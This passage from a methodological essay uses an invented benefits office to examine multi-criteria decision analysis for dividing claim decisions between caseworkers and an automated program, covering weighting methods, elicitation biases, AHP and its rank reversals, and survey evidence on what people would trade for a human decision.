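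If the office could use the mixture, it would lose nothing by passing over B. But drawing lots would mean that two people with identical claims might get different procedures, one waiting 60 days for a caseworker and the other 20 days or less. The office could instead divide claims by type, sending sickness claims to caseworkers, for example, but the averages would then no longer hold, because some types of claim are harder than others. If the board rejects both ways of mixing, B may be a reasonable compromise between A and C, but a linear weighted sum can't rank it first unless the board also sets a constraint. If the board required a person to decide at least 70% of claims, for example, only A and B would remain, and B would score 0.31 to A's 0.21.

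### What depends on the straight lines

Some of these results don't depend on the shape of the value functions. B is undominated on the raw figures in the table. C also beats A at the board's weights, as long as the board prefers fewer errors, shorter waits, lower costs and more human decisions. A gains at most 0.2 over C on human decisions, but it loses 0.4 on errors and also does worse on waiting and cost.

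C's lead over D is less secure. D scores 0.67 on errors because 70 is two-thirds of the way from 90 to 60. If the board considered 70 errors almost as good as 60 and scored them above about 0.82, D would win. But there is a good argument against scoring them that high, because each wrong decision harms a different claimant and each additional one does as much harm as those before it.

A straight line is harder to defend for waiting. A claimant may be able to borrow enough to get through 20 days but not 60, in which case most of the harm comes after the third week. C would then score more than 0.73 on waiting, and its lead over D would grow. The price of a day would also vary, since cutting the wait from 60 days to 50 would be worth more per day than cutting it from 20 to 5. The break-even points of 0.53 and 805 euros hold only for straight lines.

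The result that B can never win also depends on how the options are scored. Suppose the board of the invented office thinks that having people decide 70% of claims is nearly as good as having them decide every claim, and scores it at 0.95 instead of 0.68. With weights of 0.65 for human decisions, 0.25 for errors and 0.05 each for waiting and cost, B comes first with 0.71, ahead of A with 0.65.

### When adding is the wrong way to combine scores

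In a weighted sum, one objective can't change how much another matters. Smith and Dyer explain that with three or more attributes, and leaving aside technical conditions, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that people's trade-offs among any of the attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest.

The invented office can test preferential independence by asking its board twice how much more per claim it would pay to have people decide 70% of claims instead of 30%. First, suppose the office makes 60 wrong decisions per 1,000. At the prices above, the board would pay 72 euros. Then suppose the office makes 200 wrong decisions per 1,000, and many of them cause people to lose their homes. If the board would now pay 150 euros for the same increase, preferential independence fails. The board values human decisions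 more when errors are severe, and a weighted sum cannot represent that preference, whatever weights it uses.

In a more familiar example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, someone who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish can't score the wine without knowing the main course. They report that many analysts blame such failures on badly chosen attributes, in which case the remedy is to choose better ones. The invented office might separately count the wrong decisions that no person has examined, and give them more weight. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, describe criteria that aren't really independent as a serious trap for the unwary analyst.

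Fairness between groups is a common reason for such failures. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes how the engineering consultancy Woodward-Clyde tried to score pay rises separately for three ranks of staff. But how much of its earnings the firm would give up to raise the lowest rank's pay depended on what the two higher ranks were getting. If they got large rises, it seemed right to spend more on bringing the lowest rank to a comparable level. The firm decided to use a single attribute for pay and trust its planning committee to consider equity. An office that scored waiting times separately for sick and unemployed claimants could have the same problem.

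Even when the trade-offs are stable, the value of improving one attribute may depend on the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a person who values health, length of life and spending money, and for whom better health is worth more the longer she lives. Her trade-offs between any two of these don't depend on the third, so an additive function exists. Analysts usually build such a function by asking questions like which level of health is halfway between 0.2 and 1, where 1 is perfect health. She would naturally answer 0.6, but the midpoint in the correct additive function is about 0.45. The question works only if the value of improving one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others, which Smith and Dyer call difference independence. They say practitioners ask it all the time, often without mentioning this condition.

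Some economists doubt that comparing the strength of two preferences means anything. Mark Machina wrote that if asked to do so, he would ask what that meant, since no choice he could make would reveal the answer. Dyer responds that people are willing to compare improvements, even when no money is involved. That shows that the question is easy to answer, but not that the answers measure anything. Asking what someone would pay for each improvement gives the answers a clearer meaning, but it brings back the assumption that prices don't depend on how much money is available.

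When trade-offs are stable but improvements affect one another's worth, a multiplicative form may fit:

1 + K·V(a) = (1 + K·k₁v₁) × (1 + K·k₂v₂) × … × (1 + K·kₙvₙ)

The constants k₁ to kₙ resemble weights but needn't add up to 1. Each is the total score of an option with the best level on that attribute and the worst on all the others. K is set so that an option that is best on every attribute scores 1. If the constants add up to 1, K is zero and the formula reduces to an ordinary weighted sum. If they add up to more than 1, K is negative, and doing well on one objective makes the others matter less. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive, and improvements on different objectives reinforce one another.

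Suppose the invented office's constants are 0.6 for errors and 0.3 for each of the others. They add up to 1.5, and K is about −0.74. Going from the fewest human decisions to the most then adds 0.30 to the score of an option that is worst on everything else, but only 0.17 if errors are at their best level. This form can therefore make human decisions matter more when there are many errors, but it also makes shorter waits and lower costs matter more, in exactly the same proportion. If the board thinks that errors raise the importance of human decisions alone, its trade-offs aren't stable, and the office needs different attributes or a more complicated model.

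The multiplicative form takes more effort and does not change the order of the options for this choice, with C at 0.84, D at 0.78, B at 0.41 and A at 0.31. *Practical Value Models* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 2012) argues that the right model depends on the decision and the purpose of the analysis, and defends simplifications where they are appropriate. An office could reasonably begin with a sum and try the multiplicative form if the leading options are close.

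### When the results are uncertain

All these scores treat the figures in the table as certain, but nobody knows exactly how many errors the program will make next year. A value function ranks results that are certain. Keeney explains that averaging its values isn't a reliable way to rank options with uncertain results, because the function contains no information about how people feel about risk. For uncertain results, analysts instead use a utility function, which they build from choices between gambles. They then compare options by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

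At Woodward-Clyde, for example, vice-president Keshavan Nair considered what share of its fee income, from 0 to 8%, the firm should retain as earnings. He found a sure 2% just as good as an even chance of 0 or 8%. So 2% has a utility of 0.5, although it is only a quarter of the way up the range.

Suppose the invented office learns that D is equally likely to make 60 or 80 wrong decisions per 1,000. The average is still 70, so D's score doesn't change if utility falls in a straight line as errors rise. But a cautious board might give 60 errors a utility of 1, 70 errors 0.8 and 80 errors 0.5. D's expected utility on errors is then 0.75, compared with 0.8 for a certain 70, and its total falls from 0.72 to 0.70.

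Adding utilities also requires a stricter condition than adding values. Suppose the board is comparing two gambles for the office's next year, each decided by a coin toss. The first gives either few errors and many human decisions, or many errors and few human decisions. The second gives either few errors and few human decisions, or many errors and many human decisions. Each level of errors and of human decisions is equally likely in both gambles, so an additive utility function must rate them equally. But the board may prefer the second, because people would be deciding most claims if errors were common. The board would then need a different utility function, such as the multiplicative one with a negative K.

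Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions under which a utility function must be either additive or multiplicative. An analyst can check them by asking about trade-offs between two attributes at a time, or about gambles on one attribute. The condition on gambles, called utility independence, holds for an attribute if people's preferences between gambles on it don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. Keeney applied the result to a six-attribute problem in the development of Mexico City's airport.

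At Woodward-Clyde, retained earnings met this condition, so the next task was to find the constants. Nair compared the certainty of having the best level of retained earnings and the worst level of everything else with a gamble that gave the best level of everything with probability p and the worst of everything otherwise. He thought the two were equally good when p was 0.67, which made 0.67 the constant for retained earnings. The constants for all ten attributes added up to 4.505, far above 1, so the multiplicative form applied, with a strongly negative K. The planning committee explained this by saying that a firm with high earnings could use them to correct other problems.

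Nair's answer also depended on the period the figures covered. He set p at 0.75 when they described a single year, but lowered it to 0.67 when they described three-year averages, since a firm can make up for one bad year more easily than for three. The invented office would also have to specify the period its 60-day wait covers, because a backlog that lasts one winter is much less serious than one that claimants face every year.

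## Getting the weights from people

Analysts can infer weights, such as the invented board's 0.4 and 0.2, from how people compare two concrete situations, a process called preference elicitation. Most people can make these comparisons, though hardly anyone knows what weight they give to waiting time. The four methods below differ mainly in whether they ask people for a score, an exact amount or just a choice.

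### Four kinds of question

In swing weighting, the board members of the invented office first picture the worst case, an allocation that makes 90 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, keeps claimants waiting 60 days, costs 210 euros per claim and has a person decide only 5% of claims. They then choose the one measure they would most want to move to its best level. Suppose they choose to cut wrong decisions to 60. That swing gets 100 points, and they score the others against it. If cutting the wait to 5 days would be half as good, it gets 50. If cost and human decisions also get 50 each, the total is 250, and dividing each score by 250 gives a weight of 0.4 for wrong decisions and 0.2 for each of the others.

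Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, used this method with experts who were ranking dry foods, such as cereals, nuts and spices, for two United Nations agencies concerned about contamination. The experts ranked hypothetical foods, each with the highest level on one attribute and the lowest on the rest, then gave the top one 100 points and scored the others in proportion.

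The method assumes that people can judge proportions such as "half as good", which is hard. Montibeller notes that rankings are easier to give and more stable. But a ranking wouldn't be enough to choose an option for the invented office. If the board says only that errors matter most, the weight on errors could be 0.4, which makes option C best, or barely above 0.25, which makes option D best.

In the trade-off method, also known as the indifference method, the board compares two allocations that differ only in cost and errors. The first costs 40 euros per claim and makes 90 wrong decisions per 1,000. The second costs 210 euros per claim but makes fewer errors, and the board states how many it could make and still be just as good as the first. If the board says 75, then saving 170 euros per claim is worth as much to it as avoiding 15 wrong decisions per 1,000. Those 15 are half the range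 for errors, so with a straight-line value function, cost has half the weight of errors. Two more such questions, about waiting and human decisions, determine all four weights, because the weights must add up to 1.

Like the weighted sum, this method assumes preferential independence. It also assumes there is an answer, but someone who thinks no saving could ever justify a wrong refusal can't name a number.

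Even swaps, which the consultant used to choose between rented offices, rely on the same kind of exchange. In the invented office, D makes 70 errors per 1,000 and C makes 60. At the prices implied by the board's weights, the board can lower D's errors to 60 and raise its cost by 113 euros, from 40 euros per claim to 153, without making D better or worse overall. Next, the board lengthens D's wait from 5 days to 20, to match C's, and takes off 46 euros in compensation. This imaginary D costs 107 euros per claim and has a person decide 5% of claims, while C costs 100 euros and has a person decide 30%. C now dominates, and the board never had to put a price on a human decision, which may be the price it finds hardest to set. But the margin is only 7 euros, so a small mistake in either swap could mean that C does not dominate.

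Discrete choice experiments ask people only to choose. Researchers describe two or more options by their attributes, let each participant pick one, and repeat this with different combinations. A claimant might see this pair:

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | 60 | 80 |
| Days waiting | 50 | 20 |
| Who decides | The program | A caseworker |

In the usual statistical model, each service has a value V, which is a weighted sum of its attributes, and the chance that someone picks Service 1 is

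P(1) = exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂))

Two services of equal value each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the better one's chance rises as the gap in value widens. A computer finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. If having a caseworker adds 0.6 to a service's value V and each day of waiting subtracts 0.03, people would wait up to 20 days longer for a caseworker. The model assumes that participants weigh all the attributes instead of looking at only one and, in its simplest version, that they all have the same weights.

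### Why one person can give several answers

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, separate biases that people correct once someone shows them the logic from biases that persist anyway. Most of the biases that affect weights persist.

One of the most serious biases is insensitivity to ranges. When the invented office dropped option D and kept its old weights, the value it implicitly placed on avoiding a wrong decision fell by about a third. People tend to do the same thing unprompted, because they think of a weight as the importance of the topic and hardly adjust it when the range changes. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt therefore advise against asking how important an objective is, or having people divide 100 points among objectives. They warn that even swing and trade-off questions, which do state the range, may not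 cure the bias. The office could test for it by asking half the board about cutting the wait from 60 days to 5, and the other half about cutting it from 60 to 30. If each day saved is worth the same, the smaller cut is worth about 55% as much, so if the first group gives its cut 50 points, the second should give about 27. If the second group also gives 50, it is scoring the importance of waiting in general and ignoring the size of the cut.

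People also give an objective more total weight when someone splits it into parts. Suppose the invented office replaces waiting with two attributes, days until a decision and days until the first payment, and the board gives each the 0.2 that waiting had. After rescaling, waiting has a third of the total weight, and C's lead over D shrinks from 0.06 to less than 0.01. Two remedies are to weight waiting as a whole before dividing its weight, and to describe all the objectives in similar detail. The size of the effect is uncertain because some researchers have criticised the design of the splitting experiments, but the first remedy takes almost no extra work.

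A related bias is a drift towards equal weights. Montibeller saw it in a project on animal diseases for the British environment department, where officials' swing weights clearly put public health above animal welfare, wider society and trade. The final tool gave all four 25%, because different weights would have been politically difficult to justify. He adds that a detailed review found no further evidence of the bias. In his example, the cause seems to have been politics more than psychology. The drift would still matter in the invented office, where D beats C by 0.67 to 0.66 if all four weights are equal.

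Anchoring means starting from some number and not moving far enough from it. An analyst who asks whether avoiding a wrong decision is worth 1,000 euros will probably end up with a lower price than one who starts at 50,000. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report an experiment in which irrelevant starting points influenced people's valuations, and thinking of reasons against the starting point reduced the effect. They also suggest using several starting points, which will show the office how much the price depends on where the analyst started, though not which price is right.

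Answers can also depend on whether a question describes a gain or a loss. Montibeller asked six rabies experts to value changes in a health system's ability to treat people after exposure to the virus, and the value function for improvements had a different shape from the one for cuts. Caseworkers in the invented office currently decide every claim, so the board would be giving up human decisions. A swing question that starts at 5% presents those decisions as a gain instead. The board might well demand more in return for giving them up, so the office should ask the question both ways.

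Choosing and matching can give different answers too. Matching means filling in the number that makes two options equally good, as in the trade-off method. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a much higher cost. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose picked the one that saved more lives. Others filled in a missing figure for the same programmes, and almost none of their answers implied that preference. When people choose, they seem to favour whichever option is better on the attribute that matters most, while matching makes them think about rates of exchange. A choice experiment might therefore give errors more weight than trade-off questions would, and there is no neutral third method for deciding which is correct. An analyst can show the board both results and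 ask it to reconcile them.

That advice makes sense only if people are partly working out their preferences as they answer, as Montibeller believes. His food experts began a two-day workshop with two criteria, trade and disease, and ended with four. He treats such models as tools for learning and cross-checks swing weights against a few trade-offs. It is hard to tell whether people are learning what they want or following the analyst's suggestions. If the members of the invented board give similar weights to a different analyst a month later, they have probably learned something about what they want.

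None of this helps much against a board member who raises the weight on waiting because they want the program. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all such motivated biases hard to correct. Setting the weights before anyone calculates the totals may help, although members can often guess which way a weight will push the result.

### Ratings of what people would hand over

Much of the evidence on people and machines comes from ratings, which measure what people like but not what they would give up for it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with some experience of AI about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each participant rated one task from each area on how much of it they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), assuming the AI could do all of it. The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication,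 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health, the lowest of the nine areas.

The researchers then looked at which other answers went with wanting more automation:

| Difference between answers | Change in desired automation (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI | +0.47 |
| One point more desire for the AI to lead | +0.20 |
| Had already used AI for the task | +0.16 |
| One point more expected savings | +0.07 |
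| One point more worry about a less fulfilling life | −0.08 |
| One point more concern about privacy | No detectable change |

Trust clearly stands out, but each person gave these answers within minutes of one another, and trusting an AI with a task may be nearly the same as wanting it to do the task. Nobody was asked to choose between privacy and anything else, so the privacy result doesn't mean that people would give up their privacy easily.

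Wheeler and colleagues asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task. The median was 10 dollars for a one-off service, 29% of answers were zero, and one was 200,000 dollars. This spread shows how hard it is to come up with a price from nothing. The paper also emphasises that participants wanted to keep oversight or final authority. But participants explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say in only 8.8% of the 2,156 written answers that the researchers could classify. In 66.2%, they asked for the AI to help or work alongside them, which leaves open who would decide.

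They also describe a study by Shao and colleagues (2025) of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. The two groups may agree on the facts, since an expert can be right that a task doesn't need a person and a worker can still want to do it, out of pride or to keep a job. To turn that wish into a weight, someone would have to ask how much quality or pay the worker would give up for it.

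People's stated preferences can change when they are asked about a trade-off. In a survey by Diprose and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred AI that could explain itself, but the survey didn't mention that explanations might make it less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries that had to weigh accuracy against explainability. The juries' answers differed starkly from the physicians', and the paper suggests that the missing trade-off may partly explain why. Physicians are also in a different position from jurors, since they may have to justify a recommendation to a patient.

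### What people would give up for a human decision

Medicine has the most choice experiments of this kind. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of the 30, and the format in which the AI presents its results often mattered least. In one Australian study from the review, 82 professionals were asked about AI in radiotherapy. They valued keeping control themselves, with the AI assisting instead of acting autonomously, at 32 minutes of time. They valued keeping accuracy at its current level, instead of letting it fall, at 111 minutes, about three and a half times as much.

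Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) seem to have found the opposite in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They had 1,027 Danish adults choose repeatedly among hospital AI systems. Whether a physician had final responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the total weight, and the system's performance for 6.6%.

The ranges explain part of the contrast. Ploug and colleagues assumed that no hospital would use a system worse than its physicians, so performance varied only from "equally good" to "significantly better". They acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have changed the weights. Respondents might have reacted very differently to a system that missed twice as many tumours. The result does show that they would reject a significantly better system to keep a physician responsible, but the wording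 doesn't specify how much accuracy they would lose. The wording also combines making a decision with answering for it, although the two can be separate.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* describes the same problem in a Chinese study. Speed unsurprisingly seemed unimportant there, since the time to a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes while accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%. A percentage of total weight means little without the range, which headlines about such studies usually omit.

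Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, used numbers, which makes it possible to calculate how much of one feature people would give up for another. They asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose between programmes that differed in who read the mammograms, how accurate the AI was, who owned it, whose data it had learned from, how it used their own data and how long results took. Screening is free in Australia, so the researchers measured how many days people would wait for a feature they preferred, instead of how much they would pay. All figures in the table are relative to reading by two specialists who can both see the AI's results. The last column is the study's estimate for each arrangement divided by its estimate for accuracy, which the researchers described as the share of radiologists that the AI outperforms.

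| Who reads the mammogram | How much sooner results would have to come | Or how many more radiologists the AI would have to outperform |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist and the AI | 10 days | 14 percentage points |
| Specialists, except for cases the AI rates very low risk | 21 days | 29 points |
| The AI alone | 39 days | 52 points |

Results currently take 14 days, and accuracy in the experiment ranged only from 75% to 100% of radiologists, so a screening service could offer only what the first row describes. The other two rows extend a straight line far beyond the values participants saw, and are better read as "more than a service could offer" than as exact amounts.

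The averages also hide large differences between three groups of participants, none of which is described by the average of 39 days. The first group, 40% of participants, cared most about accuracy and had no detectable objection to the AI working alone. Another 42% objected so strongly that, by the same arithmetic, results would have to come over 100 days sooner to compensate. For the remaining 18%, the estimates imply a preference for less accurate AI, but this is probably due more to fitting a model to a small group than to what these women wanted.

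Pearce and colleagues repeated one question within the survey, and only 74% of participants answered it the same way both times. Only 21% had known that two radiologists read each mammogram, so most were learning how screening works while stating preferences about changing it. The researchers caution that people may choose differently when the choice is real.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, studied a problem almost identical to the invented office's. They told people in the United States and Britain that an AI program could decide benefit claims sooner than public servants but would wrongly reject more of them. Participants rated each combination of time saved and added errors from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Although these are ratings, each one covers both a gain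 and a loss, so they reveal a trade-off. A third study, in the United States, had people choose between pairs of AI programs.

On average, the Americans in the first study accepted 2.4% more false rejections for each week saved, and the British accepted 5%. But the Americans started from a wait of eight weeks and the British from four, so both groups accepted about 0.2% more false rejections for each 1% cut in waiting time. The figure was also 0.2% in the third study, which described speed in percentages. The agreement may be a coincidence. If it isn't, people were responding more to the proportion of the wait saved than to the number of weeks, and an office could change its survey results by changing the starting wait it mentions.

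This rate can serve as a check on the board's weights for the invented office. Moving from C to D cuts the wait by 75%, from 20 days to 5. At this rate, that would justify about 15% more false rejections, or 9 more per 1,000 if all wrong decisions were false rejections. The board's weights justify only 4 more. D makes 10 more errors per 1,000 than C, so Dong's participants would have found the two options nearly equal on speed and errors, whereas the board clearly prefers C.

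The British study also came close to isolating the value of a human decision. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the average rating was 45.4, on the human side of the midpoint, so people slightly preferred a human decision for its own sake. Telling them that a rejected claimant could seek redress from a person made no detectable difference.

In both countries, benefit claimants were about 6 points out of 100 less willing than other participants to accept the AI. The other participants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the British study paid them for correct guesses. An office that surveys the general public, or asks its board to imagine being a claimant, would therefore probably get weights more favourable to the program than claimants would give.

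### Language models as interviewers and stand-ins

A careful interview takes an analyst hours, so offices tend to question a board rather than thousands of claimants. A language model could ask every claimant the swing question, explain the ranges, ask again from a different starting point and point out conflicting answers. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites systems that already help people explore their values in a similar way before serious illness, with gains in engagement and clarity.

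Sim and colleagues built an agent to decide in a person's place in advance care planning, where people say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Fifteen participants aged 40 or over told the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, about their preferences. They then considered whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The agent and the participants agreed on 86.7% of the decisions.

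For comparison, the paper cites evidence that relatives and other human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. But those proxies often have to rely on wishes expressed years earlier, or guess at wishes never expressed, while the agent had just heard the person's wishes. The agent's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. If most people want resuscitation after a treatable infection and refuse it when they are dying, a fixed rule that uses no information about the individual might match their choices nearly as often as the agent did. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones may predict people's choices better, but their accuracy would need the same comparison.

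Participants imagined several roles for such an agent: drawing out their wishes, preparing them for hard choices, defending their stated wishes in a family dispute, or deciding with a person's sign-off. The first fits the invented office best. A model that suggests weights for a claimant to approve anchors her judgment, and if she approves without thinking, the weights are the model's. This would particularly concern the office because one of the weights determines how much a machine gets to decide. The office could have people interview a random sample of claimants and compare the resulting weights with those the model collected. If claimants who talked to the model gave less weight to having a human decide, the office would have to find out why before using either set.

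## Multi-criteria methods applied to human-machine allocation

Methods for dividing work between people and machines seldom weight objectives the way the invented office's board did. For *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, staff of the US nuclear regulator screened 8,729 records for methods published since 1983 and kept 123 sources. Over 39% of these were qualitative, meaning that they describe possible arrangements without measuring anything. Nearly 25% were quantitative, and the rest combined the two approaches. The quantitative methods weren't significantly newer, so the field does not seem to be moving steadily towards them.

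Even the quantitative methods mostly simulate the work or measure how well people and machines do it. In one, a person and a robot assemble a device together, and the robot takes over more tasks when the person slows down or makes too many errors. Setting the error limit trades quality against leaving work with the person, but the limit appears in the method only as a trigger for reassigning tasks.

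Measurements can still supply the rows of a table like the invented office's. Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology*, describe how Idaho National Laboratory helped plan a control-room upgrade at a working nuclear plant. They used workshops built around operating scenarios, with standard questionnaires on workload and how well people understood what the plant was doing. But a power company can't work out from a workload score how much extra workload it should accept for a cheaper control room.

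### The analytic hierarchy process

Some researchers have scored people against machines directly using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), Thomas Saaty's method for deriving weights from pairwise comparisons. Evaluators rate how important one objective is relative to another, on a scale where 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 overwhelmingly more. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if errors score 5 against waiting, waiting scores 1/5 against errors.

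The comparisons below come from an example in *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 UK government manual, and are labelled here with three of the invented office's objectives.

| | Errors | Waiting | Cost | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 | 5 | 9 | 3.56 | 0.75 |
| Waiting | 1/5 | 1 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Cost | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three entries. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means, 4.73, gives the weights, known in AHP as the priority vector. Saaty calculated the weights as the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights for three objectives and usually very similar ones for more.

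The three answers don't quite fit together. If errors are 5 times as important as waiting, and waiting is 3 times as important as cost, errors should be 15 times as important as cost, but the board said 9. To measure the mismatch, an analyst multiplies each entry in a row by the weight of its column, adds up the results and divides by the row's own weight. In a perfectly consistent table of three objectives, this gives exactly 3. Here it gives 3.029, and the consistency ratio follows from that:

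(3.029 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 0.0145

0.0145 / 0.58 = 0.025

0.58 is the average value of the first figure for tables filled in at random. Analysts commonly accept a ratio below 0.1, so the board passes. It couldn't have done much better, because the scale stops at 9 and the board couldn't enter 15. The manual lists this limit among the objections to AHP. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, defend the scale as derived from theory and tested on problems with known answers. They think a method should tolerate a little inconsistency because real judgments contain some.

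Passing the consistency check shows only that the answers agree with one another. In *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI* (2024), the language model GPT-4 played "virtual experts" who compared criteria for choosing security measures, and their consistency ratio was well below 0.1. An office could get equally consistent weights that none of its board members or claimants hold.

Finally, people compare the options in pairs on each objective to score them, then combine each option's scores in a weighted sum.

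### Scoring people against computers

Papantonopoulos's doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *A decision model for cognitive task allocation*, used AHP to compare people and computers on mental work. The hierarchy has four levels. Designers start with a function, such as scheduling a machine, and break it down into the cognitive processes it requires. They set performance criteria for each process, such as speed or scope, and judge how well a person and a computer would meet each criterion. The model combines these judgments into one weighted average for the person and another for the computer. A 1993 conference paper with the same title added a third candidate to the model, a person and computer working interactively.

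Suppose the invented office applied this to deciding whether to excuse a missed deadline. Checking the dates makes up 0.3 of the function and judging the excuse makes up 0.7. The program scores 0.8 on the dates and 0.3 on the excuse, while the caseworker scores 0.2 and 0.7. The weighted total is 0.55 for the caseworker and 0.45 for the program. The breakdown is more useful than the total here, since the obvious arrangement is for the program to check the dates and the caseworker to judge the excuse.

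Papantonopoulos tested the model on production scheduling in a flexible manufacturing system, a factory whose machines can switch between products. One group of participants designed an allocation with the model and another without it. The group with the model was better at identifying performance requirements and design trade-offs, and showed less bias in its decisions.

The experiment compared designs, not the results of using them in a factory, so it can't show that the model led to better schedules or fewer mistakes. The first result is also unsurprising, because the model makes designers go through the requirements one by one. It is still useful evidence that a structured method changes what designers notice.

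The model is in effect a much more detailed, numerical Fitts list. Like the original list, it leaves the quality of the resulting jobs, economics and other factors for designers to consider afterwards.

Fuzzy versions of AHP let people give vague answers. A comparison might be "about 3" instead of exactly 3, meaning that values near 3 fit well and values near 2 or 4 hardly fit at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Man-machine function allocation based on fuzzy analytic hierarchy process*, chose this approach because designers find it hard to put numbers on the relative weights of the factors. They applied it to the cruise stage of an airliner's flight and concluded that it was feasible and effective, though one worked example can establish feasibility but hardly effectiveness. *Multi-criteria analysis* expresses doubt that the mathematics of fuzzy sets matches how people are actually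 vague, and notes that nobody has found a way to calibrate the sets that non-specialists can follow.

### Importance of what?

The invented office's board said that errors were overwhelmingly more important than cost, without being told how much either could change. Over the office's ranges of 90 to 60 wrong decisions per 1,000 and 210 to 40 euros per claim, weights of 0.75 for errors and 0.07 for cost imply paying about 60,000 euros to avoid one wrong decision, compared with 11,300 under the board's earlier weights. The board might defend the higher price, but more likely it meant that accuracy is more important than money in general.

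The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) says that weighting criteria by their perceived importance is "not a valid approach". Saaty and colleagues argue, by contrast, that weights tied to ranges are only scaling constants and don't represent importance. In their view, a criterion people have long lived with can become important in its own right, independent of the particular options.

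The invented office has to choose between 60 errors and 70, and a general view that accuracy comes first doesn't determine what those 10 errors are worth, though people do hold such views and a public body might reasonably announce one. The pairwise format doesn't depend on the vague question. The board could instead compare the full swings in errors and cost, as the guide allows.

### When a second supplier changes the winner

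Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call rank reversal the best-known drawback of AHP. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that adding an option can change the order of the existing options, even if the new one is a copy of one of them.

Suppose the invented office uses AHP to compare only options C and D, giving errors and waiting equal weight. It rates C 3 times as good as D on errors, and D 4 times as good as C on waiting. In the original form of AHP, the scores on each objective are shares that add up to 1. Then a second supplier offers a program identical to D, and the office adds it to the comparison.

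| | Errors | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, before | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| D, before | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| C, after | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.356 |
| D and its copy, after (each) | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.322 |

C has now overtaken D because the two identical programs split the points for speed, much as two similar candidates can split a vote. Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, questions Belton and Gear's evidence, but readers can check the arithmetic here.

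Saaty and colleagues argue that such reversals are sometimes right. They describe a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats until the shop assistant finds another just like it. She may then buy the hat she liked less, to avoid meeting someone in the same one. Her choice is sensible because she cares about being the only one with that hat, and an analyst could have listed that as an objective. A benefits office has no reason to think less of a program because two firms sell it, and could even use this to bargain for a lower price.

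Their other, more practical reply is to use AHP's "ideal mode", which divides an option's value on each objective by the best value on that objective. D then leads C by 0.67 to 0.63, and adding the copy changes nothing. If a later option is faster than D, it scores above 1 for speed and the existing scores stay the same. This works because it ties the scale to the original options, which is close to what the critics wanted.

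*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) similarly avoids the problem by linking the weights to how the scores are scaled. In the invented office, raising the weight on waiting from 0.50 to 0.59 when the copy is added would restore D's lead at the same ratio. The right software settings can therefore prevent this kind of reversal, but they cannot repair weights that came from a question without ranges.

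### Choosing among AI tools

Multi-criteria methods are more common in the related problem of choosing which AI system to buy. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026), in the journal *Array*, simulated a medical institution choosing among ten AI diagnostic models that differed in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the models with five methods under four sets of weights, each representing a different setting, and examined how the rankings changed with the weights. All the options were AI tools, so the study does not address whether a doctor or an AI should make the diagnosis.

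The five methods differ in how they treat an option that is good overall but bad at something:

- The weighted sum lets a strength make up for any weakness.
- AHP does the same, with scores from pairwise comparisons.
- TOPSIS favours options close to an imaginary one that is best on everything, and far from one that is worst on everything.
- VIKOR considers an option's total shortfall from the best levels, and also its largest shortfall on any one objective.
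- PROMETHEE compares the options in pairs and balances each one's weighted advantages against its disadvantages.

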